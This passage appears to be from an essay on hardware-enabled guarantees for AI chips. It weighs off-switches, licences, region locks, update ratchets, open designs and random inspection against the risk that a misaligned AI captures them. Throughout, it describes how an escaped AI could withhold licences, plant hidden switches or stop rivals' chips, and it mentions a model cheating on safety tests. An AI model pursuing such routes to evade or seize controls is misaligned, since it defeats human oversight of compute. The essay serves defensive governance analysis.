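Dividing the keys to an off-switch makes it harder to capture. Designers can also limit how far the controls can restrict a chip's owner, so that anyone who captures them gains less. Outsiders would then need a way to check that the chips contain no hidden switch.

### Chips that only report

The safest design produces evidence about a chip's use but cannot restrict that use. The owner of a FlexHEG device set up this way could run anything. The guarantee processor might sign a statement that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing how the model works. Aarne and Petrie say that such devices would give governments no new power to restrict computing directly. Owners would know what each statement contained and could refuse to provide it.

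This design also removes two other ways an AI could stop chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that updates could be voluntary, because each statement would show which version of the rules it used. An AI therefore could not stop a chip by withholding an update. The enclosure would only have to show signs of tampering, so it would need no fuses that could destroy the chip.

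The drawback is that a violator can stop verifying. Governments would then have to respond with sanctions or a ban on further chip sales, and Aarne and Petrie concede that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to care about such penalties. A state might also hide chips by reporting them missing. One remedy Aarne and Petrie suggest is to refuse those chips operating licences, but that would bring back the off-switch.

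Evidence might help people act against a misaligned AI running on stolen chips, though sanctions would not deter it. If a developer caught its model cheating on safety tests and warned other governments, those governments might suspect a trick to slow them down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that verifiable records from the data centre could make such a warning credible.

A chip that now only reports might be able to do more after an update. In the design that Petrie and Aarne recommend developing, the guarantee processor sits on the AI chip's data path, so new firmware could make the processor block the data. An intruder with the update keys and access to a rival's servers could install such firmware.

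A device that only measures power use, as a FlexHEG prototype does, could not block anything. But measurements from outside the data path are easier to falsify than those from inside it. Designers therefore have to choose between more reliable evidence and a stronger assurance that nobody can use the device to block a chip's work.

### Limits on connections between chips

The "fixed set", which limits the chips that can work together, comes from the RAND researchers who proposed slowing unlicensed chips. Petrie and Aarne describe how encryption could enforce a similar limit:

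1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the devices it will send data to.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each of those devices and sends the copies.
4. The recipients use the session key to read the data. Other chips cannot read it.

They roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power. O'Gara and colleagues point out that encrypted connections would also protect models from theft, so developers have their own reason to want them.

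How much someone could do by capturing the mechanism depends on how the processors obtain the public keys. If they need permission from a central service, whoever controls that service could prevent a rival from forming a new cluster. Storing a table of keys on each processor would remove the need for permission, but the authority could then no longer examine a suspicious cluster and refuse it.

A permanent limit would also have to allow for broken hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A set of chips fixed for life would therefore need spares. If an authority approved replacements instead, an AI that captured that authority could gradually degrade a rival's cluster by refusing them, though the rival would have time to respond.

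Connection limits mainly affect training. A captor could use them to stop rivals from building large new models, but the rivals could still run existing models that fit on small clusters. An escaped AI could also keep running on a small cluster, so the limits would do little to shut it down.

### Region locks that cannot single out a chip

A region lock cannot single out one chip if the chips contact the landmarks anonymously. A device can also time its exchange with the landmarks itself and keep the result private. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, it could then confirm only that it is in a permitted area, in a signed statement.

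A captor could still stop every chip in an area by switching off the landmarks serving it, and might be able to target a single company this way. If a lock required a reply within one millisecond, chips could be at most 100 kilometres from a landmark, and one developer might own nearly all the AI chips within that distance. A limit of 10 milliseconds would allow 1,000 kilometres. A shutdown would then probably affect many companies, and more chips would have a second landmark within range.

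Wider areas give smugglers more room, however. Anonymity also prevents officials from using the lock against one dangerous project inside a permitted area.

### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

Under RAND's milder penalty, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and Aarne consider a slower fallback mode that nobody could revoke, but warn that the speed is hard to choose. If it is too high, the authority has little control, and if it is too low, the guarantee is almost worthless.

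In the earlier example of 100 units of computing power, a misaligned AI has 5 exempt units and everyone else has 95 units whose licences have expired.

| Guaranteed speed | Units everyone else still has | The AI's share of what is running | Time to finish a normal 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | Never |
| 1% | 0.95 | 84% | 27 years |
| 10% | 9.5 | 34% | 2.7 years |
| 25% | 23.75 | 17% | 1.1 years |
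| 50% | 47.5 | 10% | 200 days |

On these figures, 10% looks like a reasonable compromise. It would leave the AI's opponents with almost twice its computing power, but a dangerous project would need ten times as many chips to train at the same speed as before. The main weakness is that an escaped AI on unlicensed chips would keep running, though more slowly.

A full off-switch can block every use of a chip, so it gives the most power both to the legitimate authority and to anyone who captures the mechanism. A licence that chips need only for very large training runs gives them an intermediate amount of power.

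### Computation that nobody can forbid

The FlexHEG papers propose a baseline ruleset that a device would fall back on when its licence or rules expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could permit any work on a small enough cluster, or particular workloads that an authority had already approved.

To qualify as a small cluster, the devices would have to confirm how many of them were connected and that the cluster's link to the outside was too slow for it to be part of a larger one. Aarne and Petrie would set the size to match what malicious actors could obtain anyway, such as a few consumer graphics cards.

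This would greatly reduce the damage from a captured licensing authority. A company with 100,000 locked chips could divide them into small clusters and run monitoring models on them, although rearranging the network might take a while. An escaped AI that fitted on a small cluster could also run on locked chips, but the switch would still prevent it from training a large successor.

To approve a workload, an authority would sign a description of the permitted work, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that most chips used only to run models might then need no licence. Overseers could have their monitoring models approved in advance, so that nobody could later stop those models from running.

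Approval would be irrevocable, which is dangerous because people might not discover what a model can do until long after its release. If officials approved a misaligned AI before anyone noticed its goals, the baseline would protect it too. An expiry date on each approval would solve this, but would also give a captor another renewal to withhold.

Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early FlexHEG devices. It would also be difficult to repair. If an owner found a way to make a large cluster look like many small ones, the authority could publish a fix but could not make the owner install it. Any power to force the fix would also let a captor rewrite the baseline.

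### Rules that can only become more permissive

Aarne and Petrie use the term "ratchet" for a rule that can be loosened but never tightened. The easiest way to create one is to make updates voluntary. Owners would install new rules only if they preferred them, so an AI that took control of the update process could not impose a stricter rule or lock chips by withholding the next version.

Regulators could no longer start with mild rules and tighten them as they learned about new dangers, for example by adding a licence requirement. They also could not force owners to fix a security flaw. Owners would have to examine updates before installing them, because a malicious update could contain a hidden lock along with changes they wanted.

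It would be better if the chip itself rejected any update that tightened the rules. That is hard when the rules are ordinary software, because no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave from its code. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Petrie and Aarne mention in connection with checking workloads. The check would be much easier to build if the rule were a single number. If the rule were a maximum size for training runs, for example, the chip would only have to check that the new maximum was no lower than the old one.

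A ratchet would have to start with strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI incident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure how large it is. New chips would then block every computation above a moderate size, and regulators would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. The first of these chips would go to data centres that run only approved models. An AI that influenced the regulators could delay exceptions for its rivals but could not revoke those already granted.

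Better algorithms would gradually weaken these rules, because computations below the original limit might become dangerous and nobody could lower that limit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers' chips could encourage updates without a deadline by sending new models only to devices running recent firmware. Owners who declined an update would miss the newest models, but their chips would still work.

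### Rules about later rules

A more ambitious safeguard would permit stricter rules but forbid abusive ones. However, it is hard to define abuse precisely enough for a chip to recognise it. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. A rule that slowed a type of chip used by only one state might still technically comply with that ban.

Narrower bans seem more practical. For example, a permanent rule that each firmware version must last at least 60 days would stop a captor from cutting the update interval to a few days and then issuing no more updates. The chip could check this by comparing two numbers. But the rule would also prevent the legitimate authority from shortening the interval in an emergency.

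Such limits need a part of the device's logic that no update can change, as Petrie and Aarne explain. A mistake in that part would be permanent.

A rule that lets an AI model decide whether a chip may work is worth forbidding in advance. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on the owner's premises could review records of a workload and judge whether it complied. A wrong judgement leads to a wrong report if the chip only reports, but if the judgement can halt the chip, a model with a hidden loyalty could stop a rival's work without interfering with a licence or a key.

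Owners could instead make the rules themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes binding commitments, in which an owner sets a rule on its own devices that it cannot withdraw for a fixed period. Two rivals could take turns committing portions of their chips. They would not need a central authority, which an AI could capture.

An intruder who took over a rival's systems could commit all of the rival's chips to a rule that blocked training for a year, and the rival would be unable to undo it. A short maximum term and a waiting period before a commitment took effect would reduce this risk, but they would also make honest commitments less reassuring.

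### Publishing the design

All these limits depend on the chip having no undisclosed way to stop working. One way to check is to publish the guarantee processor's design for outside experts to study. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already develop roots of trust, the components a device relies on to check its firmware and prove its identity. Aarne and Petrie think these designs might form part of a FlexHEG device. They expect patient public review to produce safer chips than commercial development, where companies rush out products that buyers cannot properly assess.

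Reviewers can miss a deliberate weakness that looks like an ordinary design choice. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the National Security Agency weakened two US cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that experts from rival countries develop the design together and justify each choice to one another. This joint work matters most for the enclosure, because mathematical proofs can establish much more about software and circuits than about physical defences.

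Publishing one component also reveals little about the others. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors. Some of them power a system processor that has access to everything in the GPU. A hidden switch in that processor could stop the chip even if the guarantee processor beside it did only what it was supposed to.

Publishing a design also helps attackers. Aarne and Petrie reply that the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know the design anyway. Their argument is weaker for an AI that no state has given access to the project, though such an AI might steal the design files.

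AI systems might also do much of the reviewing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests having AIs write new verification software and using at least as much computing power to have other AIs examine it. If the writers and reviewers were copies of one misaligned model, the review would not be independent, however much computing power it used. Review by human experts and models from different developers would be safer, but probably slower.

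### Using separate makers

The guarantee processor and the enclosure do different jobs, so Petrie and Aarne would let different organisations design and manufacture them. An AI that had influenced one company could then plant flaws in only one of the two. It could not, for example, put a backdoor in the processor and also weaken the enclosure so that accomplices could reach that backdoor.

Separation protects less well against a shutdown, because either part alone might be able to stop the chip. The processor's maker could hide a command that blocks the data, and the enclosure's maker could hide a remote trigger for the tamper response, so each maker's work would still need to be inspected separately.

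Aarne and Petrie also consider having two rival blocs make the enclosures for each other's chips, since each bloc would want to build an enclosure that the other could not open. They reject the same exchange for guarantee processors because a bloc might deliberately put flaws in the licence mechanism.

### Taking finished chips apart

A factory might build something other than the published design. Aarne and Petrie would therefore send the guarantee processors to randomly chosen test sites run by somebody other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for more thorough tests. They would feed the devices unexpected inputs, set off the tamper response, and compare detailed images of the circuits with the design. Because imaging is expensive, they might image only some of the sample.

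If n chips contain a hidden switch and inspectors examine a fraction p of all chips, the chance that they examine at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 bad chips and a sampling rate of one in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one bad chip is 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, although they mislabel the formula as the chance of sampling none. The table shows other cases, including one in which inspectors image only a tenth of the sample.

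| Chips with a hidden switch | One in 1,000 examined | One in 10,000 examined |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works best against the most important attack here, a lasting shutdown of a rival's chips. To stop a rival with 100,000 chips for long, an AI would need switches in most of them, and inspectors would almost certainly examine at least one chip that had a switch. A hundred such chips could easily escape the sample, but they could only interrupt a large training run until engineers removed them.

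Inspectors can examine a bad chip without recognising it. If the imaging method cannot reveal a change to the chip, they will miss it however many chips they open. They will also miss a flaw in the approved design, because the chip will match that design. Inspection does not cover firmware installed afterwards, which needs attestation and a code review.

Petrie and Aarne suggest doing some of the guarantee processor's work on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits people can configure after manufacture. Their regular structure makes physical changes easier to see, and anyone can audit the configuration. Loading different configurations that do the same job would also make many flaws impractical to plant at the factory, because the attacker would not know which circuits would do what. But an intruder who could replace the configuration would not need to plant a flaw there.

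### Whether variety protects or adds ways to stop

Using several designs from different makers might prevent one flaw from disabling every chip. Whether it does depends on how the designs are combined.

The table compares ways of combining different guarantee processor designs in one chip. It assumes that there is a 5% chance that an AI can take control of any given design, and that flaws in different designs are independent.

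| Processors in each chip | Chance the AI can stop the chip | Chance the AI can free the chip from its rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two, and both must allow the work | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two, and either can allow the work | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three, and the majority decides | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If both processors must agree before the chip works, using two different designs nearly doubles the risk of a shutdown, because an AI could stop the chip by exploiting a flaw in either one. Petrie's mixture of security blocks has the same weakness. With four kinds of block, each with a 5% chance of such a flaw, an AI would have a 19% chance of being able to stop the chip.

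Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors that settle disagreements by majority vote. This looks much better, but they warn that extra processors may create more opportunities for a single compromised one to sabotage the chip. A vote can overrule a processor's wrong answer but can't stop that processor from damaging its neighbours. The circuit that counts the votes would also have to be trustworthy, since a flaw there could stop the chip whatever the processors decided.

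Variety across the fleet works differently. Suppose four designs each control a quarter of the world's AI chips. The chance that an AI can stop at least one quarter rises from 5% to 19%, but the chance that it can stop them all falls from one in 20 to one in 160,000. The average share of chips it could stop remains 5%. This trade-off favors defenders, because an AI with a small amount of exempt hardware has to stop nearly all its rivals' chips to dominate.

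Each company would need a mixture of designs to benefit fully, which would make its clusters harder to run. The controls would also be easier to escape, because an AI or a smuggler could find the weakest of the four designs and buy chips that use it.

Variety across the fleet is therefore more useful for preventing a shutdown of every chip than adding processors that must all agree. The table below compares the main design choices, including the quorum and licence length.

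| Design choice | Capture route it blocks or limits | Protective use it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that only report | Withholding licences or destroying their keys | Stopping a project that ignores sanctions, or an AI on stolen chips |
| A reporting device outside the data path | Signed firmware that turns the device into a switch | Collecting evidence that an owner cannot easily falsify |
| Connection limits with keys stored locally | Taking over or blocking a central approval service | Refusing permission for a suspicious cluster |
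| Anonymous region locks over wide areas | Ignoring one company's chips | Stopping one dangerous project, or smuggling within the area |
| A guaranteed minimum speed | Withholding licences or destroying their keys | Stopping an escaped AI completely |
| Small clusters always allowed | Withholding licences from people who run defensive models | Stopping copies of an AI that fit on small clusters |
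| Approved workloads always allowed | Withholding licences from approved monitoring models | Stopping an approved model that turns out to be misaligned |
| Voluntary updates | Withholding updates, or imposing malicious firmware by deadline | Tightening the rules or forcing a security fix |
| A permanent minimum lifetime for updates | Shortening the deadline and then issuing no more updates | Changing the rules quickly in an emergency |
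| An open design reviewed by rivals | A flaw planted in the published components | Keeping details of the defences from attackers |
| Separate makers for processor and enclosure | One captured supplier planting flaws in both | None directly, though there are more suppliers to inspect |
| Dismantling a random sample | A hidden switch added to many chips in the factory | None directly, though inspectors destroy some chips |
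| Several designs across the fleet | One flaw that stops every chip | Keeping every chip locked, because the weakest design offers a way out |
| A low quorum for licences | Blocking licences by capturing a few key-holders | Stopping a project that a few key-holders support |
| Longer licences | Blocking the licence service for a short time | Quickly stopping an AI on chips that nobody can find |
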